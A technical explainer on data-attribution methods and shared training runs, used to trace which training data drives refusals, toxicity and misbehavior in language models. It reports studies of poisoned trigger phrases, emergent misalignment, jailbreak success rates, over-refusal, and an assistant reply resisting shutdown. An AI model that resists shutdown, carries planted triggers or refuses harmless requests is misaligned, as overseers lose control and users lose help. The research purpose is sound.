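A shared run can test the effect of repeating data different numbers of times. Leaking an answer four times raised accuracy on the leaked questions by about one point, while leaking it 144 times raised it by 19 points.

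These conclusions depend on the experiments being independent. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. This is stricter than having no interactions, because it also forbids any experiment from having a main effect on another's outcome. If it holds, the effect of each experiment is its outcome in the shared run minus its outcome in a run with no experiments.

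Bordt and Pawelczyk test for dependence before the main run:

1. Take an intermediate checkpoint of a similar model.
2. For each experiment, train a copy for a few more steps with about 1% of the data replaced by that experiment's data.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments in every copy. This gives a table with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each outcome.
4. Train one more copy with the data from all the experiments.

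If the experiments are independent, a copy trained on one experiment's data should change only on that experiment's outcome, and the copy trained on all the data should match the separate copies. When the researchers tried this with benchmark answers, they found clear dependence. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects of one experiment on another among their own ten.

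The test covers only a few training steps from one checkpoint, so it may miss effects that develop over a whole run. It also tries the experiments only one at a time and all together, so it could miss interactions that cancel each other out. A non-significant result is reassuring only if the measurements were precise enough to detect an effect large enough to matter.

### Why safety interventions usually fail this test

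Safety interventions tend to break the independence condition because they affect the same outcome. In the invented factorial described earlier, the ASR was 40% at baseline, 26% with refusal dialogues alone, 30% with rephrasing alone, and 22% with both. In a shared run, the developer would see only the 22%. Comparing that with the baseline would credit each intervention with an 18-point reduction, for a total of 36 points, twice the actual reduction.

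The dependence test would reveal this immediately, because training on refusal dialogues would change the attack success rate (ASR), which is also the outcome used to measure the effect of rephrasing. Choosing different tests for the two might not help, because refusal dialogues about fraud could also make a model refuse requests about weapons. Developers usually hope for this kind of generalization.

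The amount of data changed is another obstacle to sharing a training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that an experiment that changes much of the corpus may alter the model's general behavior and therefore the outcomes of other experiments in the same run. Rephrasing every document with a safety score of 1 to 3 could change about a fifth of a web corpus, far more than their ten experiments changed in total. Filtering and rephrasing at this scale therefore need separate models.

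### Safety questions that can share a run

Shared runs are better suited to questions about particular facts or triggers, each with its own outcome. For example, a developer could study how often a poisoned document must appear before a trigger phrase works, or whether removing duplicates stops a model from repeating a planted phone number. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the prompt-revealing trigger worked even in a model with 179 million parameters, so a small shared run could answer some of these questions. Others would need a larger model, since the benefit of their mathematics data appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters.

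A shared run could also test whether rephrasing removes dangerous knowledge. The developer could invent several hundred compounds, give each a fictional harmful effect, and randomly assign them to four groups. The training data would describe the first group plainly, the second with an added warning and the third with harmfulness tags, and would omit the fourth. The developer would compare how often the model correctly identifies the compounds' effects in each group. With 200 compounds per group and an accuracy of about 25%, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

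This experiment would measure the model's knowledge rather than its refusals, but warnings about some compounds might still make the model refuse more questions about the others. The developer can check for this by training one short branch on only the warnings and another on only the plain descriptions. If the warnings change the model's answers about the plainly described compounds, the two groups of compounds belong in separate runs.

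## How data-attribution methods score training documents

Branching and shared runs reduce the compute needed to compare models trained on different data. Data attribution uses one or more trained models to score each training document by its contribution to a chosen behavior. A developer could use the scores to look for the documents that made a model refuse harmful requests, without training a new model for every combination of interventions.

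To define the scores, give each training document i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means that the document counts as normal, and a weight of 0 removes it. Let f(w) be a number measured on the resulting model, such as its log-odds of refusing a certain request. Finding f exactly takes a training run for every set of weights, so attribution methods approximate it. The main methods address slightly different questions:

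| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How would f differ if the developer retrained without this document? |
| Datamodel | How much does this document change f on average, across random subsets of the data? |
| Influence function | How would f shift in the finished model if this document counted slightly more? |
| TracIn | How far did the training steps on this document directly push f? |
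| TRAK | How would f change without this document in a simplified, linear version of the model? |
| MAGIC | How would f in this particular training run respond to a slight change in the document's weight? |

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing it with other text are different changes, so an estimate of one's effect does not apply to the others. A filter that keeps the number of training tokens fixed replaces the documents it removes with other text.

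### Leave-one-out and datamodels

The leave-one-out score is the simplest:

score of i = f(all documents) − f(all documents except i)

Leave-one-out scoring, which measures how the model changes when it is retrained without a given document, needs a training run for every document, and run-to-run noise would usually hide the effect of one document among hundreds of millions. The score also misses effects that many documents share. If a thousand refusal dialogues train the same behavior, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each scores near zero.

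Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, remove many documents at a time. The method has three steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record f.
3. Fit a regression that predicts f from which documents were in the subset.

The fitted datamodel is

f̂(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the documents i in subset S

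In tests on image classifiers, the predictions almost exactly matched the true results for subsets that the regression had not used. Each true result was the average over 100 models trained on the same subset, so the predictions matched a recipe's average behavior, not any single run. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry, 2024) notes that the regression finds the right coefficients if it has enough models, but that training them takes a lot of compute.

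A datamodel is a designed experiment. Each document is a factor with the levels out and in, each subset is a configuration, and θᵢ estimates a main effect. The factors can just as well be groups of documents. Fitting a datamodel to the eight invented results for rephrasing (P), refusals (R) and tags (T) gives

ASR ≈ 40.5 − 9P − 13R − 4T

where each letter is 1 when the intervention is on and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are the main effects from the factorial. The prediction for the full recipe is 14.5%, close to the actual 14%, but for tags alone it is 36.5%, when the actual rate was 40%. The regression has no terms for interactions, so it can't reproduce the finding that tags do nothing by themselves.

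When fitting a datamodel, a balanced design keeps two-factor interactions from biasing the main effects. Random subsets do this only on average, and the interactions add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points in this example. A developer with a handful of groups should therefore choose a balanced set of configurations instead of drawing them at random. The size of the subsets also affects what θᵢ measures. If each subset contains half the documents, θᵢ is a document's average effect in a corpus half as large, and raising the share to 90% brings it closer to the effect in the full corpus.

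If each document is a factor, there are far more coefficients to estimate than models anyone could train. The analyst then has to assume that most documents have little or no effect, as in a screening design. Sorting the documents into five groups leaves only six coefficients, including θ₀.

A more complex datamodel can include joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares such models with linear ones and finds that directly predicting a subset's result preserves joint effects that summing individual scores loses. The sum loses them for the same reason that the Shapley values discussed earlier were identical for redundant and synergistic interventions.

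### Influence functions

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on one document z. The minimum moves, and to a first approximation

change in θ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

change in f = −ε ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the document's loss, the direction in parameter space that raises that loss fastest, and ∇f is the gradient of the measured behavior. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the parameter change larger in flatter directions, where moving raises the loss on the other documents less. The influence is the change in f divided by ε. Removing one of N documents means setting ε to −1/N.

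Consider a model with only two parameters and 100 training documents. Let f be the log-odds of refusing, with gradient (1, 1). The average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, so

H = [4, 0; 0, 0.5] and H⁻¹ = [0.25, 0; 0, 2]

Two of the documents compare as follows:

| Document | Gradient of its loss | Score from gradients alone | Influence | Predicted change in f if removed |
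|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | 2 | −0.020 |

Document B has four times the influence of document A, even though A's score is twice B's when computed from gradients alone. The loss curves eight times as sharply along the parameter that A affects as along the one that B affects, so training on A can't move its parameter far.

The influence function's estimate becomes less accurate as the developer removes more data. If every document's loss is a quadratic curve with the same curvature, retraining without B changes f by −0.0202, very close to the estimate of −0.02. For removing 20 documents identical to B, the estimate is −0.40 and the true change is −0.50. For 50 such documents, the estimate is −1 and the true change is −2.

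### The EK-FAC approximation

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model the size of SafeLM, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to handle models with up to 52 billion parameters. It works as follows:

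1. Replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature.
2. Ignore the connections between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
3. Approximate each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.
4. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of the two small matrices, and measure the curvature along each combined direction from sampled gradients.
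5. Add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature, then divide by the result.

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the full matrix would have about 18 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 8 million between them.

Damping prevents division by values near zero, but it can also change the ranking. In the example above, a λ of 4 reduces A's influence to 0.25 and B's to 0.22, so A ranks above B. The amount of damping is therefore worth reporting along with the scores.

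Grosse and colleagues applied the method to a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages shared the reply's theme. One was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is reluctant to lose its human companions. Results from small models may therefore be misleading about which documents shape a large model's behavior.

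The researchers list several limits. They searched only part of the pretraining corpus and used only some of each model's parameters. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the influence scores using a pretrained model, so the scores leave out any effect of the fine-tuning.

### What influence functions estimate in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters. Neural networks have many good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining and split the gap into five parts:

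- *Warm start:* the estimate describes a change to the finished model, while retraining starts again from the initial weights.
- *Proximity:* damping holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
- *Non-convergence:* further training would change an unfinished model even if nobody removed a document.
- *Linearization:* the estimate follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- *Solver error:* the software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

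The first three accounted for most of the gap in networks for images, text and other data. For five image networks, the researchers removed one random training example at a time and measured the change in test loss. When they retrained from the original starting weights, the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes was between −0.08 and 0.12.

The estimates agreed much better with what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it, start from the finished model and find the parameters that minimize

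difference from the old predictions − ε L(z) + (λ/2) × (distance from the old parameters)²

This makes the model do worse on document z while otherwise changing it as little as possible. For the same five networks, the rank correlations with this quantity ranged from 0.52 to 0.99.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the effect of a small adjustment to a finished model, which is not what people usually want to know. These estimates are still useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. But a developer considering a filter wants to know about a model that never trained on the filtered text. A small adjustment to a finished model resembles a very late branch, and late interventions can have the opposite effect to early ones, as happened with the documents about misaligned AI.

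### Tracing gradients through training

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses checkpoints from the whole run. A training step on document z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so it changes f by about −η ∇f · ∇L(z). TracIn adds these direct effects over a set of checkpoints t:

score of z = −Σ ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

This approach avoids the Hessian but ignores how later training changes the effect of each update. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* that methods of this type poorly estimate the effect of removing a document.

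In the two-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A raises f by 0.2 and a step on B raises it by 0.1. Each later step on the whole dataset shrinks the movement along the first parameter by 40% and along the second by 5%. After ten of these later steps, A's increase in f has shrunk to 0.001 and B's to 0.06. TracIn would rank A first, although B has the more lasting effect.

More elaborate trajectory methods include this decay. For a document used at step s of a run with T steps, the estimate becomes

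−ηₛ ∇f(θ_T) · [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over the later steps] ∇L(z, θₛ)

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the decaying effects of repeated pushes add up to the inverse Hessian. For the first parameter, 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.25, which is 1/4.

That formula assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that averages past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that this mismatch was a major source of error. They derived a version for AdamW and tested both by removing an example from one training step, replaying the rest of the run and measuring the change in loss. These are some of the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes:

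| Training run | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every run, but percentage gains can mislead. The correlation in the first row improved sixfold but only reached 0.09, which is still almost useless.

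Most of the remaining error came from treating a curved response as a straight line. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left after the example. Pretraining uses fairly high learning rates and very long runs, so the scores for documents seen early are probably the least reliable. Deng and colleagues also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining. In tests on two small image networks, its rank correlation with the true size of the error was 0.83 to 0.89. A developer could use such an estimate to set aside the most doubtful scores.

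### Random projections and TRAK

Storing a gradient for every document is impractical when each gradient has billions of entries. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) compresses each gradient with a random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix to produce perhaps a few thousand numbers. Dot products between the compressed gradients roughly match those between the originals.

TRAK then treats the compressed gradients as the inputs to a logistic regression, for which a good leave-one-out approximation exists:

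score of i = (1 − pᵢ) × φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the compressed gradient for training example i, φ(q) is the compressed gradient for the target, and Φ is the matrix whose rows are the φᵢ. The term pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct answer, so examples it already predicts well get little weight. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. Averaging over several trained models makes the scores more stable.

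Compressing the gradients adds random error to each dot product. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the typical error is about 1.6% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. This error hardly matters for documents that closely resemble the target, but it can hide the effects of documents that each have only a weak influence, and a safety intervention may consist of many such documents.

### Differentiating through the whole run

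Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative of f with respect to every document's weight exactly. They treat the entire training run as one long formula and apply the chain rule backward:

1. Train the model and save enough information to reconstruct every step.
2. Calculate how f depends on the final parameters and the optimizer's final state.
3. Go back one step, and calculate how the weight of each document in that batch affected f through that step.
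4. Calculate how f depends on the state before that step, and continue back to the start.
5. Add up the contributions of each document.

The prediction for any other set of weights is then

f̂(w) = f(all weights 1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

The derivative accounts for the optimizer and all later training. Only the extrapolation is approximate, so accuracy falls as the developer removes more data. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were almost perfect when they removed 1% of the examples at random and clearly worse when they removed 20%.

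One of MAGIC's three main limits for a safety study is that it predicts how a single training run would have turned out with different data but the same random seed. A developer choosing a training recipe needs the average over seeds, which Ilyas and Engstrom suggest estimating by averaging the predictions from several runs.

Second, training has to respond smoothly to changes in a document's weight, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Standard training often doesn't respond this way, and training for a few hundred steps before tracking the weights can fix this, but documents used in those steps then get no score.

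Finally, each target needs its own backward pass through training. One pass can handle any weighted sum of targets, so the average log-odds of refusal over 400 requests counts as a single target, but its scores won't show which documents affect which requests. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use such sums to recover separate scores from fewer passes, but this loses accuracy. With 100 passes for 500 targets, the best practical method in their language-model test had an average correlation with retraining of 0.55, compared with nearly 1 when each target had its own pass.

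### Turning refusals into a differentiable target

Gradient methods need a target that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. An attack success rate doesn't qualify, because it counts a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. A common kind of substitute compares two fixed answers to a harmful request x:

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(compliance | x)

A document with a positive influence on m makes the refusal more likely relative to the compliant answer. This is easy to calculate but can mislead in several ways.

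The lengths of the two answers can dominate m. Suppose the refusal has 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and the compliant answer has 200 tokens with an average of −0.5. The totals are −12 and −100, so m is +88, which makes refusal look certain. Per token, m is −0.5, which makes compliance look more likely. Scoring only the first few tokens of each answer avoids this problem, but it gives high scores to documents that teach an opening phrase, and an attacker can bypass that phrase by writing the first words of the reply.

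How much a change in m affects behavior also depends on where m starts. If refusing and complying are the only options, raising the log-odds of refusal from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the refusal rate from 38% to 62%. Raising them from 3 to 5 raises the rate only from 95% to 99%, but adds twice as much to an average of m. A document can also raise m only by making the compliant answer less likely, for example because the model learns less chemistry. It is best to report the two log-probabilities separately, along with the same target for harmless requests, since a document may encourage refusal in general.

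The exact wording of the answers also affects the scores. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that using a single example as the target favors training documents that superficially resemble it. They instead use the target v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's internal activation for input x and v is a direction in activation space that represents a trait such as "evil". In their fine-tuning experiments, removing the highest-scoring data and retraining the model worked better with this target than with an ordinary influence function. For refusals, the developer would have to check that v represents the decision to refuse and not just the presence of a harmful topic.

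Another option stays closer to the attack success rate. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, sample several answers from the model and have a judge give each a reward r. The target's gradient is then the average of

(r − average reward) × ∇log p(answer)

If two of eight answers comply and compliance counts as 1, the compliant answers each get a weight of +0.75 and the refusals each get −0.25. This approximates the gradient of the compliance rate, using answers the model actually gives. However, if all eight answers are refusals, every weight is zero and the request provides no information. The same happens whenever a model's ASR is near zero.

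With any formula, scores calculated on the pretrained model may identify the wrong documents if the outcome of interest is the ASR after instruction tuning and benign fine-tuning. For example, the toxic forum posts discussed earlier would probably score badly on a base model, although they made the model less toxic after preference training.

### Testing scores against retrained models

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, a researcher draws random subsets of the training data, predicts f for each subset by adding up its documents' attribution scores, and retrains a model on each subset to find the true f. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true values, averaged over targets. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

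Quirke and colleagues compared four methods this way by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text 400 times. SOURCE is a trajectory method that divides the training run into a few segments, and TrackStar is an influence method that uses compressed gradients.

| Method | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.21 |

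A correlation of 0.30 means the EK-FAC predictions explain only about 9% of the variance between retrained models. Ilyas and Engstrom found a similar gap when fine-tuning the two-billion-parameter Gemma model on instructions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

Random variation between training runs can make a good method look bad. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that

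measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of models trained per subset. Here λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets, and has nothing to do with damping. For an image classifier, they estimated λ at 3.43, so even a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 it was 0.39, which limits a perfect method to 0.85 with one model. Two models per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by keeping the seed the same in every run, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores from tests that vary it.

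These tests have measured prediction loss in image classifiers and fine-tuned language models. None covers refusals or the full pretraining of a large model. Random subsets also contain similar mixtures of documents, so a method could rank them accurately and still mispredict the effect of removing every refusal dialogue.

Researchers can check the scores more directly by removing the highest-scoring data and retraining. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the heavily filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on biology text, then used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a test of dangerous knowledge. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

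Document scores did much worse in an experiment by Coalson and colleagues that Matlin and colleagues describe. The researchers pretrained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens and used EK-FAC to find the documents that made it toxic. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. The scores reflected not only toxic passages but also common function words and a few odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers adjusted for this and penalized about 2% of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

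*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark of invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them, so the correct attributions are known. Attribution got worse when several documents stated the same fact or when similar documents acted as distractors. Refusal dialogues are likely to cause both problems, because they repeat one another and closely resemble harmful conversations.

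Comparing attribution methods with each other requires no retraining but proves less than retraining does. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods of the same type, such as those using gradients, agreed moderately well, but agreement between types was low and depended on the task. If two methods disagree about which documents made a model safer, the developer can test them by retraining the model without each method's top-scoring documents in turn, and again without an equal number of random documents.

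## Using attribution scores to credit a whole intervention

Adding up the attribution scores of all the documents in an intervention, such as the refusal dialogues or the rephrased text, rarely shows how much that intervention contributed to the model's refusals. A score describes a slight change to one finished model, while an intervention is a large change to the data, often from the start of training. The appeal of adding up scores is that it would require one trained model instead of eight or sixteen.

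### Why the scores don't add up to an effect

The credit that an intervention deserves is

effect = f(trained with it) − f(trained without it)

where f is a measure of behavior, such as the log-odds of refusing a harmful request. Suppose that 1,000 refusal dialogues all teach the same lesson. If every dialogue has weight w during training, where 0 means absent and 1 means normal, let the log-odds of refusal rise by 4 × (1 − e^(−5w)). A dialogue's score is the rate at which f changes with its weight, so the total of the scores depends on which model the developer uses:

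| Weight of the dialogues in training | Rise in log-odds so far | Total of the 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 3.97 | 0.13 |

The dialogues' true effect is 3.97. In the finished model, the scores add up to only about a thirtieth of that, because the model has already learned what the dialogues teach and slightly reducing the weight of any one of them would barely change it. In a model trained without the dialogues, the total is five times too high. Averaging the total over every dialogue weight from 0 to 1 would give exactly 3.97, but that requires training models at many weights. Measuring the effect directly takes only two models, one trained with the dialogues and one without. The finished model's total can also be too high if the dialogues only work in large numbers.

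Rephrasing adds another difficulty because it replaces one text with another. The first-order estimate of its effect is the new text's score minus the old text's. A developer can score text that the model never trained on, since this only requires a gradient, but the score estimates the effect of adding a trace of that text to a finished model. Scores for documents that a filter removed have the same limitation. To measure a filter's effect, a developer has to train models with and without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their biology experiments.

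Adding the total attribution score for refusal dialogues to the total for rephrased text assumes that the two don't interact. A developer could check this by scoring the dialogues in a model trained with the rephrased text and in one trained without it, but that requires training two of the four models in a two-by-two factorial experiment.

### IF-Guide: removing, ignoring and penalizing text

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports the pretraining experiment mentioned earlier. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21% and lowered accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage by 13%.

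Their improved method, IF-Guide, works on tokens:

1. Score each token for its effect on toxic continuations, then subtract its effect on harmless ones. This stops common words such as "the" from scoring highly.
2. Find the tokens with the top 1% of scores, and rank documents by how many of these they contain and how high the scores are.
3. Go down the ranking and select those tokens, plus one neighbor on each side, until they make up 2% of the corpus.
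4. Train a new model with the loss

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

With λ at 0, the model learns nothing from predicting the selected tokens, and with λ at 1, training lowers their probability. Here are the results for a model with 410 million parameters. The toxicity figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Treatment of the training text | Toxicity | Perplexity |
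|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Replace documents containing banned words | 42.4% | 20.6 |
| Replace documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| Ignore the tokens selected by IF-Guide | 26% | 20.8 |
| Penalize the same tokens | 8.5% | 21.9 |

The headline result therefore combines two interventions. Ignoring the tokens cut toxicity by about 31 points, and penalizing them cut it by about 18 more. Only the first reduction is much evidence of what the tokens had contributed to the original model, because the penalty trains the model to avoid certain text, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do.

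Ignoring the tokens IF-Guide selected also beat the classifier filter by about seven points, even though the filter used the same classifier that judged the continuations. This may be because influence scores are a better way to choose text, or because IF-Guide selected tokens while the filter selected whole documents. Training a model to ignore or penalize tokens chosen by a low-compute classifier would separate these explanations, but the baselines did not include such a model.

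The method needs careful tuning. Toxicity was 43% with no neighboring tokens, 9% with one on each side, and 45% with two. The method also reduced fluency more in larger models, raising perplexity from 17.8 to 23.0 in a Llama model with a billion parameters. Coalson and colleagues think the small training set caused this and expect less damage with more data. But tokens selected with a 160-million-parameter model worked about as well for larger models trained on the same text.

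They also applied the penalty while training already toxic models on up to 800 million more tokens. This cut the toxicity figure by a factor of roughly 4 to 8, about as much as applying it during pretraining did. The benefit evidently doesn't depend on suppressing the tokens from the start, so the reduction is weak evidence about what the original pretraining data did.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

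Removing high-scoring text may do so little because the scores identify the wrong text, or because removal is a poor way to use them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by changing the same fine-tuning examples in several ways. They ranked the data with EK-FAC and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the user's request and rewrote the answer. Each time, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, and made the same change to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

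The main experiments tested whether four models, with one to seven billion parameters, would admit that a question has no answer. Deleting or upweighting data had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting data had strong effects in the intended direction. A further experiment made the same comparison for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows its safety scores on harmful jailbreak prompts. The model trained on unchanged data scored 79.2%.

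| Change to the examples | Predicted to promote refusal | Predicted to reduce refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| Delete them | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 88.0% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Rewrite the answers as compliance | 33.4% | 47.1% | 34.6% |

The first two rows show the changes that influence functions are supposed to predict, and none of their results are distinguishable from chance. Deleting the examples "predicted to promote refusal" did no more harm than deleting random ones.

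The third row is more encouraging. Writing refusals into random examples had almost no effect, while writing them into the selected examples raised the score by up to nine points. The attribution scores were therefore useful for choosing where to put refusals, but this result is not evidence that the original answers in those examples had made the model refuse.

In the last row, most of the damage came from the rewriting itself, since rewriting random examples did about as much harm as rewriting the best-chosen ones. The choice of examples mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the score fell from 84% to 42% after rewriting examples predicted to promote refusal, and to 63% after rewriting random ones.

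When answers were rewritten as refusals, the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 51.6% to as low as 25.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, but the score on a second set of harmless prompts rose from 64.4% to 76.4%, so it is unclear how serious the over-refusal is.

They also recalculated the influence scores after rewriting, using the same finished model from the main experiments. Examples that had seemed to work against the target behavior now seemed to promote it. A score applies to a particular text, not to its place in the corpus, so a developer can't use the original web pages' scores to predict the effect of rephrasing those pages.

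### Tracing refusals and misbehavior to their sources

Several studies have traced safety-related behavior to individual training examples and then retrained models to check those attributions. The studies below all concern fine-tuning, where retraining takes hours instead of days.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more generally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They retrained 12 times for each way of filtering the data:

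- Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference.
- Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

The scores are clearly informative, but this case also shows group effects. The whole dataset caused nearly all the misbehavior, yet removing its most influential fifth prevented only about a ninth of it. The examples are highly redundant, since training on a random 5% of them produced about the full rate of misbehavior. The scores worked best for the model used to compute them and carried over only partly to other models.

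Kowal and colleagues' study of Concept Influence comes closer to crediting a recognizable component. They fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters on mixtures of good and bad examples. Besides ranking single examples, they grouped the data by internal features that represent concepts, such as conspiracy theories or criminality. They then removed the groups with the most influence on an "evil" trait and retrained. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. This kind of test suits an intervention better because each group has a description and retraining measures the effect of the group as a whole.

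Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied refusal in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They fitted a simple linear model that uses 75 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's internal features to predict whether it will refuse. They then estimated how one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals and half helpful answers, would change that linear model. The method can show side effects of a single example. For instance, they estimated that training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog would also make features related to religious and ethnic groups more predictive of refusal.

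The linear model is a crude stand-in for the real one. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests it was right 69.6% of the time, when always guessing the commoner outcome would have scored 68.0%. Retraining gave these results on 200 requests:

| Fine-tuning data | Correct decisions | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Without examples flagged by an automatic rule | 80.0% | 96% |
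| Without flagged examples that people also judged misdirected | 84.0% | 96% |

The gain of 4.5 points over training on the full dataset amounts to nine answers and comes from one training run. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a control that removed the same number of examples at random, so retraining has not yet confirmed that the method finds the right examples.

The best evidence that a refusal can be traced to particular fine-tuning data comes from Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a midtrained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors that appeared. For each behavior, they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. This worked better than removing random examples for refusal, but no better for most of the other behaviors, such as presenting both sides of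 an issue.

They then tried the reverse. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems showed most of the behaviors but no increase in refusal. When they added the top-scoring refusal examples to the coding data, refusal returned. Since removing these examples had also weakened refusal, the two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Adding an equal number of other conversations to the coding data would make a good control.

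Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviors were already present after midtraining, which included assistant-style text, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. If so, scoring the fine-tuning data could not have found the causes, which lay in an earlier stage. Scoring pretraining documents could likewise miss the cause of a behavior that the model learned in post-training.

### The case for looking for properties

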